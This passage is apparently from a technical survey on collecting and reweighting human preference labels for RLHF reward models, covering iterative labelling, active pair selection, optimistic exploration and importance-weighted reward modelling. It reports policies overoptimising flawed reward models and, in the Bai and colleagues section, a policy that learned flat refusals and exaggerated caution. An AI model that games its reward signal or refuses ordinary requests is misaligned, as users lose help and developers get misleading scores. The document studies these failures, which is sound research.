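The researchers proposed collecting labels in large batches and keeping the reward model fixed while the policy trained. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) did this, mainly to improve label quality. With days or weeks for each batch, the team could train annotators carefully, answer their questions in a shared chat room and give them regular feedback. On a subset of comparisons, annotators agreed with the team's researchers 77% of the time, slightly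 more often than those researchers agreed with one another (73%).

Every new reward model trained on all the labels collected so far. The paper lists which models produced the summaries in each training set, and adding up its counts shows how the labels followed the policy:

| Training set | All labels | Labels with at least one summary from an RL policy | Labels comparing two summaries from the same RL policy |
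|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First | 10,800 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 41,900 | 0 | 0 |
| Third | 47,100 | 2,600 | 0 |
| Fourth | 64,700 | 14,700 | 8,700 |

The last column matters most for further training, because that training has to choose among responses the policy already tends to give. Most of those 8,700 comparisons came from two policies whose KL divergences from the supervised model were 9.4 and 19 nats. The final policy of the same size, trained against a reward model fitted to the fourth set, ended at 18 nats, so annotators had already seen outputs from a policy that had moved about as far. Policies at the same distance can still write different things, but the 18-nat and 19-nat policies started from the same supervised model and used the same KL coefficient.

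Some comparisons pair a new policy's summary with one by an older model or a person. These are useful because the reward model's loss depends only on score differences within a pair. If both summaries in every pair came from the same policy, the labels might give little information about how a new kind of response compares with an old one.

The annotators' standards could also shift during a long project. To detect this, Stiennon and colleagues included comparisons between supervised-model summaries and human-written ones in most batches. Each side's win rate stayed roughly constant, so any large change in later labels probably came from the new summaries. However, they had no systematic plan for choosing which policies to label, and they ran no comparison with an equally large set of old labels.

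### An equal-size test with human labels

In 2022, Bai and colleagues compared assistants trained with and without labels on the outputs of recent RLHF policies. The assistants trained with these labels were clearly better, but they also had about 20% more labels and better training settings. The researchers therefore ran a controlled experiment with two 52-billion-parameter policies.

Two RLHF runs used identical settings and trained only for helpfulness, but their reward models were trained on different data. One reward model was trained on about 44,000 comparisons of the initial assistant's responses. The other was trained on the same number of comparisons, divided equally among the initial assistant, best-of-$n$ samples and the series of RLHF policies. Crowdworkers compared snapshots from the two runs and clearly preferred the policy whose reward model was trained on the mixture.

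The number of labels was the same, so the gain must have come from which labels were used. Two-thirds of the labels in the mixture replaced older ones, but half of those replacements were for best-of-$n$ samples, which require no reinforcement learning. The experiment can't separate the effect of these labels from the effect of labels on the RLHF policies' outputs, so the gain may not have come entirely from newer outputs.

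The crowdworkers also changed during the project, and Bai and colleagues thought the quality of their work had probably improved, so later labels might have been more accurate whichever model wrote the responses. The training prompts differed too, because each run took some of its prompts from its own set of comparisons. Those prompts included conversation histories, so the mixture also had more recent contexts. This is still good evidence for repeated collection as a whole, in which outputs, conversations and annotators' experience all change together.

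Over about five weeks, the researchers collected 22,000 new comparisons from RLHF policies. These made up 19% of the helpfulness comparisons in the main training set, compared with a third of the mixture in the experiment. When a developer keeps every old label, each new batch has less influence on the reward model than the one before, unless the batches grow.

Meta also collected labels for Llama 2 (2023) in successive batches, using outputs from its latest models. Lambert counts 14 stages and treats the success of such multi-stage training as support for on-policy labels. This is weaker support than an experiment with equal numbers of labels would give, because the total number of labels rises with every stage.

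### Three design choices in simulation

Someone running the loop must decide what to do with old labels, old reward models and the previous policy. Testing every combination with human annotators would be very expensive, so Wolf and colleagues tested them in the small simulation described earlier, using a gold model instead of annotators. Each of the four rounds added comparisons for 1,000 instructions, followed by 6,000 steps of PPO. They repeated almost every setup with eight random seeds and tried reward models of 70 million and 160 million parameters.

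They tested three ways of using the labels:

- training on the latest round's labels only;
- training on a sample from all rounds, kept at the size of one round;
- training on everything.

When the policy restarted from the SFT model each round, all three did much better in the fourth round than in the first. In the first round, the gold score became negative once the policy had diverged from the SFT model by more than about 200 nats. In the fourth, it stayed positive even at large divergences.

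Keeping all the labels worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats. But by the fourth round that reward model had four times as many labels as the others, and larger datasets reduce overoptimisation even when every label comes from the same policy. The other two methods are a fairer test of newer outputs because they used the same number of labels in every round. Replacing labels on the SFT model's outputs with the same number on the third policy's outputs produced a large improvement, and mixing labels from all four rounds was slightly better. In this simulation, newer outputs helped even without more labels, and more labels helped further.

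Combining reward models was less useful. The researchers tried averaging the scores of every reward model so far, using the lowest of those scores, and averaging the models' parameters. With 70-million-parameter reward models, averaging either the scores or the parameters was no better overall than using the latest model. With larger reward models, both score-based methods did nearly as well as keeping all the labels. But they require the developer to run several reward models during training, whereas keeping the labels mainly lengthens reward-model training.

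The choice of starting policy had the clearest effect on safety. Restarting from the SFT model each time was the most reliable. Continuing from the latest policy preserves both the progress and the mistakes of earlier rounds. Policies trained this way overoptimised again in the second round, and their average gold score didn't rise above zero in the third or fourth. Their outputs had also become less varied, which leaves reinforcement learning with fewer alternatives to reward.

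A compromise is to start partway between the previous round's starting point and its final policy:

$$\theta_k^{\text{start}} = (1-\eta)\,\theta_{k-1}^{\text{start}} + \eta\,\theta_{k-1}^{\text{end}}$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters. If $\eta = 1$, training continues from the latest policy, and if $\eta = 0$, it restarts from the SFT model. Runs with an intermediate $\eta$ improved steadily on average, but those that had overoptimised most severely did not recover. The policy can keep the behaviour that the old reward model encouraged even after new labels correct the reward model.

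After three rounds, most methods gained little more, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth. There is a theoretical reason to doubt that the loop must eventually settle. Wolf and colleagues use the term "performatively stable" for a reward model that already fits the outputs it gives rise to:

$$\phi^{\star} = \arg\min_{\phi}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}(\phi^{\star})}\big[\ell(x,y;\phi)\big]$$

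$\mathcal{D}(\phi^\star)$ is the distribution of prompts and responses after a policy has trained against the reward model with parameters $\phi^\star$, and $\ell$ is the reward model's loss. Collecting labels on those responses and retraining would give the same reward model. A theorem guarantees steady convergence to such a reward model but requires, among other conditions, that a small change in the reward model cause only a small change in the outputs. Exponential tilting can violate this condition badly. At the simulation's KL coefficient of 0.0001, a score difference of 0.001 would multiply the odds between two responses by about 22,000 in the optimal policy.

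### How far the simulation carries over

Pooling labels and restarting from the SFT model are sensible defaults, and the reasons for both should apply to larger models. The old labels cover the outputs a restarted policy produces first, and a restart removes behaviors that a flawed reward model reinforced. The flattening after three rounds is much less likely to carry over, because it may depend on the number of labels per round, the size of the reward models and how far each policy moves from its starting point.

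The simulation also had very few labels, with only 1,000 in the first round. In Gao and colleagues' simulations, reward models needed about 2,000 to do much better than chance. Extra labels are especially valuable when there are so few, so a developer who already has 100,000 might gain less from keeping old ones.

The policies also moved unusually far from their starting points. Keeping every label helped most clearly beyond 50 nats, while the final policies of Stiennon and colleagues were 14 and 18 nats from their supervised models. The choice of labels may make less difference for developers who stop that early. Finally, the gold model produced labels immediately, so the simulation leaves out the delays of collecting them from people.

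### Cost and delay

Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons of short game clips took about five hours and would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, not much more than the $25 of computing needed for the same run. But a set of human labels often worked only as well as a set of synthetic labels 40% smaller. One possible reason was that contractors worked at uneven rates, since a burst of work produces many labels on what the agent is doing at the time and few on what it does next.

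Comparing long answers takes much more time than comparing short ones, and many developers pay specialist companies to do it. Lambert puts the cost of a small six-week contract at about $500,000. The developer and the vendor use the first weeks largely to refine the instructions, and the developer can expect to discard a larger share of the labels from those weeks than from later ones. They aim for the data to visibly improve the model by the fourth or fifth week.

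This timetable leaves the developer little time before the next delivery to check the new labels, retrain the reward model, train a policy and make it available to annotators. If any step is late, annotators continue comparing outputs from the previous model. Lambert warns that a team without a working training pipeline may spend the last weeks of a contract paying for labels on outputs from models it has little confidence in.

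Teams often can't postpone the work, because vendors plan their workforce weeks or months ahead and teams have to book popular subjects such as mathematics and programming early. Labels that a team can't use promptly often go stale. The fall in reward-model accuracy at Meta in autumn 2024 took 25 days, less than the length of a six-week contract, though other changes at the time may have contributed.

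The number of labels also leaves out some of the work and money that collecting them requires. Ziegler and colleagues point out that finding good annotators requires using test questions and discarding the work of unreliable annotators. In a short project, this can take more labelling than the training itself. Lambert thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on preference data that never contributed to a final model.

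These costs are a reason to collect labels in a few large batches, but smaller, more frequent batches reduce the risk of outdated labels. The best interval depends on how fast the policy's outputs change. A developer who makes small adjustments to an existing model may be able to use a batch for months, but one who trains a much stronger policy every week may find that a batch is partly outdated by the time it arrives.

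### What developers have disclosed

Meta described its repeated human labelling for chat characters in detail in a 2026 paper by Nie and colleagues. The paper gives the dates of the batches, the types of model that supplied the responses, and the accuracy of successive reward models on new labels. The figures come from 2024, when Meta was still repeatedly collecting human preferences on a changing set of models, two years after Anthropic's experiments.

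Less information is public about other recent models. Lambert reports that, as of 2026, no open model has come with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it. The largest recent releases of human preference data for training models are in NVIDIA's HelpSteer series. Many new teams use AI feedback or existing reward models instead of collecting any human labels.

According to Lambert, the balance between human and AI labels in the latest models is also unknown. A developer may therefore report several rounds of preference training without saying whether people judged the new outputs in each round. An AI judge can label each new policy's outputs within hours, which avoids the delay of collecting human labels, but it may have been trained on very few outputs like the ones it now has to compare.

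## Choosing which outputs and prompts annotators compare

A developer who can afford 10,000 new labels has to choose which prompts and responses annotators will compare. The simplest approach is to draw two responses at random from the latest model for each prompt, but labels on other pairs may improve the reward model more.

### Where the two responses come from

In the A/B/C summary example, fine-tuning raised the share of bulleted lists from 2% to 50%. The source of the responses determines how many of these lists annotators see in 10,000 pairs:

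| How the pair is formed | No list | One list | Two lists |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Two source-policy responses | 9,604 | 392 | 4 |
| Two best-of-16 responses from the source policy | 5,239 | 3,998 | 763 |
| One current and one source-policy response | 4,900 | 5,000 | 100 |
| Two current-policy responses | 2,500 | 5,000 | 2,500 |

(The best-of-16 row assumes that the reward model always scores lists highest.)

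Comparisons between two current responses train the reward model to rank the lists that the policy now writes. Pairing a current response with an old one gives few comparisons between two lists, but it gives 3,520 between a list and a short plain summary, compared with 1,000 when both responses are current. The labels on pairs of a list and a summary test whether the move to lists was an improvement.

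Best-of-$n$ sampling lets annotators correct the scores of responses that the existing reward model overrates, but they rarely see good responses that the model underrates.

Pairs can also combine responses from snapshots of the model taken at different points in training, as Bai and colleagues did to offset the loss of variety caused by fine-tuning. Comparing an early response with a late one teaches the reward model about changes that two late responses might not show. Bai and colleagues thought using several models may have made their data more diverse, but they didn't report testing this.

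Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, worked out when each kind of partner makes sense. One response always comes from the best policy so far. If the old labels already cover the differences between the reference policy and the optimal one, the other response can simply come from the reference policy. If not, it should come from a policy chosen to differ from the current one in ways that earlier pairs rarely did. A KL limit stops this partner from moving further than the extra information justifies. In theory, this removes the need for good old labels, but nobody can calculate the required uncertainty exactly for a neural network. In practice, developers use best-of-$n$ sampling, different snapshots or a different sampling temperature. (Kim and colleagues' two-round sampler instead draws half its pairs from a distribution fixed in advance.)

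Xiong and colleagues tested the simpler option on a 3-billion-parameter model, using a 13-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of annotators. They compared it with offline DPO, which used 77,000 old pairs. The simpler option used 25,000 of those pairs and 52,000 new ones, collected over three rounds by comparing responses from the latest policy with responses from the initial one. It reached a gold score of 2.67, against 2.15 for offline DPO. But another method reached 2.59 without new gold labels, by training a reward model on the old ones and using it to label new responses in stages. So most of the improvement didn't depend on new gold labels.

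### Selecting pairs by uncertainty

Active learning means choosing which examples to label based on what a model has yet to learn. For preference labels, the developer generates many candidate pairs and scores each with an acquisition rule, a formula that estimates how informative its label would be. The developer then sends the highest-scoring pairs to annotators, retrains the model on the new labels, and repeats the process.

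Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, describe a system built at Google DeepMind that samples 16 responses to each prompt, which gives 120 possible pairs. Its reward model has 100 small output networks, or heads, on top of a shared language model. Each head adds a fixed random network to a trainable one, so the heads disagree at first and come to agree where labels have taught them the answer. The system selects the pair on which they disagree most:

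$$(y_*,y'_*) = \arg\max_{y,\,y'}\ \operatorname{Var}_{z}\big[\sigma\big(r_z(x,y)-r_z(x,y')\big)\big]$$

Here $r_z$ is the score from head $z$, and the variance is taken over the 100 heads. If every head gives the first response a 50% chance of winning, the variance is zero. The reward model has learned that people are evenly split, so another label would mostly add noise. If half the heads give 10% and half give 90%, the average is still 50% but the variance is 0.16, and a label would help show which heads are wrong.

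For a prompt about whether a comment on drinking water was positive or negative, the pair of outputs with the lowest variance was "Positive" and "Positive sentiment", and the pair with the highest was "positive" and "Neutral". Random selection would sometimes have annotators label the first pair, which differs only in wording.

With a 9-billion-parameter policy, the system needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match offline RLHF with 200,000. The labels were simulated by a larger reward model trained on human feedback. Choosing pairs accounted for only part of the tenfold reduction, because the system also updated both models after every 64 labels and used a modified training rule that prevented performance from collapsing. A version with those updates but random pairs also beat offline RLHF, though by less. Asghari and colleagues project a thousandfold reduction at a million labels, but this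 requires extrapolating the offline curve to a billion labels, 5,000 times the 200,000 in their experiment.

The frequent updates would also be hard to reproduce with human annotators. At 64 labels per update, 20,000 labels allow about 310 updates, but a vendor that delivers labels weekly for six weeks allows only six. With larger batches, more pairs are selected before the reward model is updated, so thousands of them may address the same uncertainty.

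*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, used a different rule called double Thompson sampling, which picks each response with the probability that it is the best one available. One way to do this is to take the response that one randomly chosen head scores highest, and then the response that another scores highest. Annotators therefore spend little time comparing responses that are almost certainly bad. The method needed far fewer simulated labels than random selection to reach a high level of performance. However, the researchers updated only the reward model, not the language model, so the experiment didn't test whether the labels would still fit the outputs of a changing policy.

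*ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) compares several selection rules and recommends two new ones, DRTS and DeltaUCB, when the budget is small. Datasets built with these two rules trained better reward models and policies than datasets built with fixed rules. The paper also warns that finding the best response is a different task from finding the most informative pair. It leaves collecting human annotations to future work.

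### Close calls or clear differences

Researchers disagree about whether annotators should compare responses that seem equally good or responses that seem far apart in quality. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) argues for near-ties. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a comparison provides about five times as much information about the score difference when each response has a 50% chance of being preferred as when one has a 95% chance.

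In *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024) instead selected the pairs with the largest gap between the two outputs' rewards, as implied by a DPO policy's own probabilities. In each round, they generated pairs for 2,048 or 4,000 prompts, had GPT-4 label the top 128, and retrained the original model on all the labels so far.

The method raised win rates by 1 to 6 percentage points on average. With 512 labels on Reddit summaries, the model's summaries beat human-written ones in 60% of comparisons, compared with 56% under random selection. The method had already reached 56% with 256 labels, which suggests that it halved the number of labels needed for that win rate, although differences of a point or two are within the error of nine training runs. It had no clear benefit in the first round of 128 labels, when the model had not yet been trained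 on GPT-4's preferences.

Muldrew and colleagues attribute the gain to selecting pairs that the model confidently ranks in the wrong order, which DPO weights heavily. That can't be the whole explanation, because DPO gives a tie a weight of 0.5, so pairs with a large gap have a higher average weight only if the model ranks more than half of them wrongly. Pairs with a large gap may also help because their responses tend to differ more in content. Near-ties include near-duplicates, and training on a pair of them changes little because raising the probability of one response and lowering that of the other almost cancel out.

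The two rules therefore suit different circumstances. When a reward model's predictions are reliable, labels are most useful for close calls between clearly different responses. Once the policy has moved far from the outputs that were labeled, even confident predictions need checking. The variance rule can select either kind of pair, but only if the heads' predictions differ, so it misses errors that all the heads share.

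### Choosing prompts

If a model always gives the same answer to a prompt, annotators have little to compare. Muldrew and colleagues therefore tried selecting the prompts with the highest entropy, estimated from eight responses each, but this gave no consistent improvement. Different wordings of the same answer raise their entropy estimate, which also tends to be higher for long answers because it sums the uncertainty of every token.

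*Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (2024) proposes a rule for avoiding similar pairs in a large batch. The rule combines the reward model's uncertainty with a measure of how widely the chosen prompts are spread in the network's internal features, so that annotators also compare responses to unusual prompts. The researchers tested it on existing datasets of human preferences about summaries. The human labels make this a useful test of how to choose among old outputs, but the responses came from older models, so it doesn't show whether the rule suits a new policy.

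Asghari et al. and *ActiveUltraFeedback* both leave prompt selection to future work. For a deployed model, recent user conversations are a sensible starting point, because choosing prompts by uncertainty alone might favour ones that users rarely send.

### Getting the policy to try something new

Selection is limited to the responses a policy generates. Suppose the source policy writes lists 2% of the time. With 16 responses per prompt, 4% of prompts would have at least two lists, so selection could provide up to 400 list-to-list pairs in 10,000, instead of the 4 expected from random pairing. Selection would hardly help with a kind of response that the policy writes one time in a million.

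Optimistic exploration changes what the policy generates. A well-known version is exploratory preference optimisation (XPO), introduced by Xie and colleagues in 2024. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid Preference Optimization for Alignment*, describe it as DPO with one added term:

$$\min_{\theta}\; -\sum_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\in D}\log\sigma\big(\Delta_\theta(x,y_w,y_l)\big) \;+\; \alpha\sum_{i}\log\pi_\theta(\tilde y_i\mid x_i)$$

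$\Delta_\theta$ is the difference inside the DPO loss, each $\tilde y_i$ is a response from the reference policy, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of exploration. The added term falls when the policy gives less probability to the reference responses and so more to others. If those other responses have already lost comparisons, the first term rises, which counteracts the shift. If nobody has compared them, the labels don't counteract it. The policy then generates these responses, annotators label them, and the next update keeps only what people liked. The method is optimistic because it treats untested responses as promising until labels show otherwise.

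Under suitable assumptions, the gap between XPO's policy and the best policy shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ labels, ignoring logarithmic factors. One assumption is that the probability of every response stays within a fixed factor of its probability under the reference policy. This limit matters in practice because the added term doesn't separate promising new answers from gibberish.

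XPO doesn't use labels the developer already has. Bose and colleagues' hybrid method adds a random sample of $\gamma$ old pairs to the new ones in each round. With $\gamma = 0$ it is the same as XPO, and if $\gamma$ is too large, the old pairs discourage exploration. The old pairs don't need to include good responses. The method can learn how much some features matter even from comparisons between poor responses, so the new labels can be used to learn about the rest.

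In a linear model with $d$ features, methods that use only old labels or only new ones need on the order of $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ labels in the worst case to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy. The hybrid method needs about $d\,d_{\mathrm{hyb}}/\varepsilon^2$ new labels, where $d_{\mathrm{hyb}}$ is the number of feature directions that the old labels cover poorly. If the old labels cover 90 out of 100 directions well, the number of labels needed falls roughly tenfold, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. This count excludes the old labels, which is reasonable for a developer who already has them.

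The experiment was much simpler than training a language model. It used simulated preferences among 500 possible responses and began with 500 old pairs. The hybrid method came closer to the best policy than purely offline or online methods with the same total number of labels. This supports the mathematics, but it is still uncertain how much the method would help a language model whose features change during training.

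### How instructions limit the labels

The question annotators answer also affects which responses the labels cover. Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers provoke harmful replies and pick the worse of two. Each choice gave the same information about that pair as picking the better reply would have, but it also determined how the conversation continued, and so which replies were compared next.

Suppose each of a model's replies independently has a 90% chance of being acceptable, and annotators compare two replies at each turn. If they always continue from the better reply, 97% of conversations will contain only acceptable replies after three turns. If they always continue from the worse one, only 53% will, so later labels will often concern conversations that have already gone wrong, and few will show how a good conversation continues.

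The labels contained so little information about what a very good reply would be that a flat refusal was enough for a high score, and the policy could learn to refuse just by recognising harmful requests. This helps to explain why its scores on these prompts reached the upper tail of the labelled range. The researchers had hoped for a model that explains why a request is harmful and tries to dissuade the user.

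They also collected less varied data for this task. About 42,000 of the 44,000 harmlessness comparisons came from the initial assistant and the other 2,000 from best-of-$n$ sampling, with none from the later RLHF policies. Training on a larger share of ordinary requests partly fixed the exaggerated caution. For future work, they recommended asking annotators to choose the best reply. But in early experiments, some crowdworkers were confused by having to provoke harm and also choose the least harmful reply, and made mistakes.

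### Whether informative pairs are too hard to judge

An unusual pair of outputs may be informative for the reward model but hard for a person to compare. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns that choosing questions only for how informative they are can produce unnatural ones, such as a choice between a very bad option and an irrelevant one. It recommends also considering how easy a question is to answer.

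Random mistakes reduce the advantage of selecting pairs but may not remove it. If annotators accidentally choose the wrong output with probability $q$, the information in a close comparison falls by a factor of $(1-2q)^2$. Suppose a selected pair would be five times as informative as a random one if both were judged equally well. With 20% extra mistakes on the selected pair, it is still 1.8 times as informative as the random one. The advantage disappears at about 28%. Systematic mistakes are worse. If annotators consistently prefer a confident but false answer, more labels reinforce the error.

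The simulations don't show how often either kind of mistake occurs. Asghari and colleagues' simulated annotator chooses randomly according to the Bradley-Terry model, so its reliability depends only on the gap between the two responses' scores, not on how strange the responses are. The same simulator also judged the final policies. Muldrew and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave the same answer more than 90% of the time when they checked its consistency, but they used 50 pairs from an existing dataset, not pairs chosen by their method.

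A developer can test the objection by having several people label a sample of selected pairs and a sample of random ones. If agreement is much lower on the selected pairs, the developer should change the acquisition rule to exclude the hardest comparisons, or give annotators more time. The random pairs are worth collecting whatever the result, because selected pairs don't represent the policy's usual outputs. Training on selected pairs alone therefore creates a new mismatch, and accuracy on them is weak evidence of how well the reward model scores a typical response.

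## Reweighting old labels

A developer who can't pay for new labels can still change how much each old one counts. Importance weighting, a standard statistical method, gives more weight to labelled pairs that the current policy is likely to produce and less to the rest. In principle, this corrects for a change in the policy without new judgements, but the weights soon become so uneven that only a few labels have much effect, so developers have to make the weights less extreme.

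### The weight for a labelled pair

Suppose the source policy wrote both responses to each prompt. The probability that a particular label appears in the dataset is then

$$P_{\mathrm{src}}(x,y_w,y_l) = P(x)\;\pi_{\mathrm{src}}(y_w\mid x)\;\pi_{\mathrm{src}}(y_l\mid x)\;P(y_w \succ y_l\mid x)$$

The prompt has to come up, the policy has to write each of the two responses, and the annotator has to prefer $y_w$. Replacing the source policy with the current one changes only the two middle factors. The importance weight is the ratio of the new probability to the old:

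$$w(x,y_w,y_l) = \frac{P_{\mathrm{cur}}(x,y_w,y_l)}{P_{\mathrm{src}}(x,y_w,y_l)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{cur}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{src}}(y_w\mid x)}\cdot\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{cur}}(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{src}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

If $\ell$ is the reward model's loss on one pair, then $\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{cur}}[\ell] = \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{src}}[w\,\ell]$, so the weighted average loss over old labels has the same expected value as the plain average loss over new ones.

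The annotator's choice probability cancels only if people would still judge the same pair the same way. If their preferences have changed, the weight also needs the ratio of the new choice probability to the old one, which can't be known without asking annotators again. Similarly, the prompts cancel only if their distribution stays the same. When users start asking different questions, as they did at Meta in autumn 2024, the weight above corrects for the new responses but not for the new prompts.

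The method also requires overlapping support: the source policy must have been able to write anything the current policy writes. Language models meet this condition in theory, just as they satisfy global coverage. But some sampling methods discard unlikely tokens, and even when they don't, an extremely improbable response almost certainly won't be among the labeled ones.

Finally, the developer must know how likely the source policy was to write each labelled response. The developer can easily calculate this if they still have the model, but usually can't if the responses came from people or another company's model. *Beyond IPS* (2026) addresses a similar problem in advertising, where a system may not have recorded how likely it was to show each advert. It trains one reward model for several candidate policies, with a loss weighted towards a mixture of them.

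### How many labels remain

In the A/B/C summary example, multiplying two of the density ratios (1/7 for A, 10/7 for B and 25 for C, the bulleted lists) gives the weight for each kind of pair:

| Types in the pair | Labelled pairs | Weight of each | Sum of weights | Sum of squared weights |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A and A | 4,900 | 0.020 | 100 | 2 |
| A and B | 3,920 | 0.204 | 800 | 163 |
| B and B | 784 | 2.04 | 1,600 | 3,265 |
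| A and C | 280 | 3.57 | 1,000 | 3,571 |
| B and C | 112 | 35.7 | 4,000 | 142,857 |
| C and C | 4 | 625 | 2,500 | 1,562,500 |
| Total | 10,000 | | 10,000 | about 1,712,000 |

The sums of weights match the numbers of pairs that the current policy would write, so the correction works on average. But the effective sample size, which estimates how many equally weighted labels would be as informative, is tiny:

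$$n_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{10{,}000^2}{1{,}712{,}000} \approx 58$$

Four annotators' choices now account for a quarter of the loss. If one of them clicked the wrong button, the mistake would affect the reward model's training as much as if 625 people had made it.

The effective sample size can also be too high. With four list-to-list pairs expected, about 2% of datasets of this size would contain none. The formula would then give around 375, even though the labels would contain no information about which lists are better. The sum of the weights can reveal this problem, because it would be only about 7,500. The weights should average close to 1, and a much lower average suggests that the current policy produces kinds of output that the labels don't cover.

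Reweighting works much better in the paragraph-counting example, where the source policy wrote plenty of every kind of answer but the reward model was too simple. The policy had moved from writing mostly one or two paragraphs to writing mostly two or three. Comparisons between two- and three-paragraph answers get a weight of 4.5, and comparisons between one- and two-paragraph answers get 0.22. With unlimited labels, the reward model's fitted coefficient on length changes from 0.35 to −0.35, exactly as it would with new labels. With 10,000 labels, the effective sample size is about 1,600.

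Real responses are hundreds of tokens long, and each response's weight is the product of its per-token ratios. If the logarithm of the weight follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$, the effective sample size of $n$ labels is roughly $n e^{-s^2}$. At $s = 3$, which is modest for a policy that has moved tens of nats, 10,000 labels have an effective sample size of about one.

### Trading bias for variance

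Developers can make the weights less extreme, though the weighted loss then no longer matches the current policy's outputs. Flattened weights, which the statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira proposed in 2000, raise each weight to a power $\eta$ between 0 and 1. At $\eta = 1$ the correction is complete, and at $\eta = 0$ every label counts equally. Relative weights compare the current policy with a mixture of the two policies instead of with the source policy alone:

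$$w_\alpha = \frac{P_{\mathrm{cur}}}{\alpha P_{\mathrm{src}} + (1-\alpha)P_{\mathrm{cur}}} = \frac{w}{\alpha + (1-\alpha)w}$$

A relative weight can never exceed $1/(1-\alpha)$, which is 10 for $\alpha = 0.9$. Applied to the same 10,000 pairs, the methods give:

| Weights | Weight of a C and C pair | Share of total weight on pairs with a list | Effective sample size |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 1 | 4% | 10,000 |
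| Full | 625 | 75% | 58 |
| Flattened, $\eta = 0.5$ | 25 | 27% | 2,390 |
| Relative, $\alpha = 0.9$ | 9.9 | 42% | 1,370 |
| Flattened, $\eta = 0.001$ | 1.006 | 4% | almost 10,000 |

The paragraph-counting example shows the drawback of moderation. With $\eta = 0.5$, the two kinds of comparison balance exactly and the reward model learns that length doesn't matter, which is halfway between the old answer and the right one. With $\eta = 0.001$, the fitted weight stays at about 0.35, and the reward model is as wrong about the current policy's outputs as it would be without reweighting.

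### Off-policy corrected reward modelling

Ackermann and colleagues built a training method on these weights, which they call off-policy corrected reward modelling (OCRM). It is their answer to the problem that a misspecified reward model converges to the wrong parameters. The ideal version would retrain the reward model after every policy update, which would take far too much computing, so they work in stages:

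1. Sample pairs from the SFT model and label them once.
2. Train a reward model on those labels, weighting each pair for the current policy. In the first stage all the weights are 1.
3. Train the policy against this reward model on 100,000 samples, with a KL penalty measured from the policy at the start of the stage.
4. Reset PPO's value network, which predicts the average score, and the optimiser's memory of past gradients. Then return to step 2.

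They also prove an error bound for step 2. Let $\tilde\phi$ be the parameters fitted to $n$ weighted labels, and $\phi_{\mathrm{cur}}$ the best parameters for the current policy's outputs. If no weight exceeds $W$ and no pair's loss exceeds $C$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{cur}}(\tilde\phi) - \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{cur}}(\phi_{\mathrm{cur}}) \;\leq\; 4W\,\mathfrak{R}_n + W C\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}}$$

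The Rademacher complexity $\mathfrak{R}_n$ measures how easily the reward model could fit random noise in $n$ examples. Both terms shrink to zero as labels accumulate, so the estimate becomes consistent again. But both are proportional to $W$. In the summary example $W$ is 625, so shrinking the second term to a given size takes 625², or about 390,000, times as many labels as it would with equal weights. The theorem assumes full weights. Flattening them lowers $W$, but then the reward model converges to different parameters. Ackermann and colleagues add that a corrected reward model doesn't guarantee that the policy will reach the optimum.

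The first OCRM experiment is a toy problem where each action is a point on a plane and the reward model is a network with only four hidden units. It used full weights and retrained the reward model every 200,000 samples. With ordinary PPO, the reward model became less accurate as the policy moved, and the true reward rose and then fell. With OCRM, the policy came close to the optimum in three stages. The experiment demonstrates the theory well because the reward model is clearly too simple and a two-dimensional action keeps the weights manageable.

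The language experiments used an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model, which labelled 278,496 pairs from each SFT model and always preferred the response it scored higher. It also judged how often the trained policies beat the datasets' reference responses:

| Task | Policy | DPO | PPO | OCRM, two stages | OCRM, three stages |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Reddit summaries | Pythia 1B | 43.7% | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
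| Reddit summaries | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 76.1% | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Reddit summaries | Pythia 2.8B | 64.8% | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Reddit summaries | Pythia 6.9B | 70.3% | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Short chat answers | Pythia 1B | 12.4% | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Short chat answers | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 67.6% | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

The first row averages three random seeds, and each of the others uses one. The 6.9-billion-parameter runs used GRPO instead of PPO. In the summarisation experiments, the three-stage runs used as many policy samples as PPO, so the improvement didn't come from longer policy training. But some baselines look weak. PPO did much worse with the 2.8-billion-parameter model than with the 1-billion-parameter one, which inflates the largest gain in the table.

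Further runs supported the overall result. When GPT-4.1 nano replaced the gold model as both labeller and judge, the win rate rose from 57.0% with PPO to 70.4% with three stages. In a longer single-seed run, four stages reached 74.4% and five reached 74.9%, so the improvement was levelling off. The extra reward-model training increased the total running time by about a fifth. Output diversity fell slightly, from 11.9 to 11.3 distinct meanings in 20 chat answers.

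### What produced the gain

The weights in these language experiments were almost equal. Ackermann and colleagues used an exponent of $\eta = 0.001$ and a relative-weighting parameter of $\alpha = 0.9$ throughout. Without relative weighting, a pair with a log-ratio of 100 nats gets a weight of only $e^{0.1}$, or about 1.1. Relative weighting caps every weight at $10^{0.001}$, or about 1.002. Weights can fall further below 1 than they can rise above it, but a pair's log-ratio has to fall to about −700 nats before its weight is halved.

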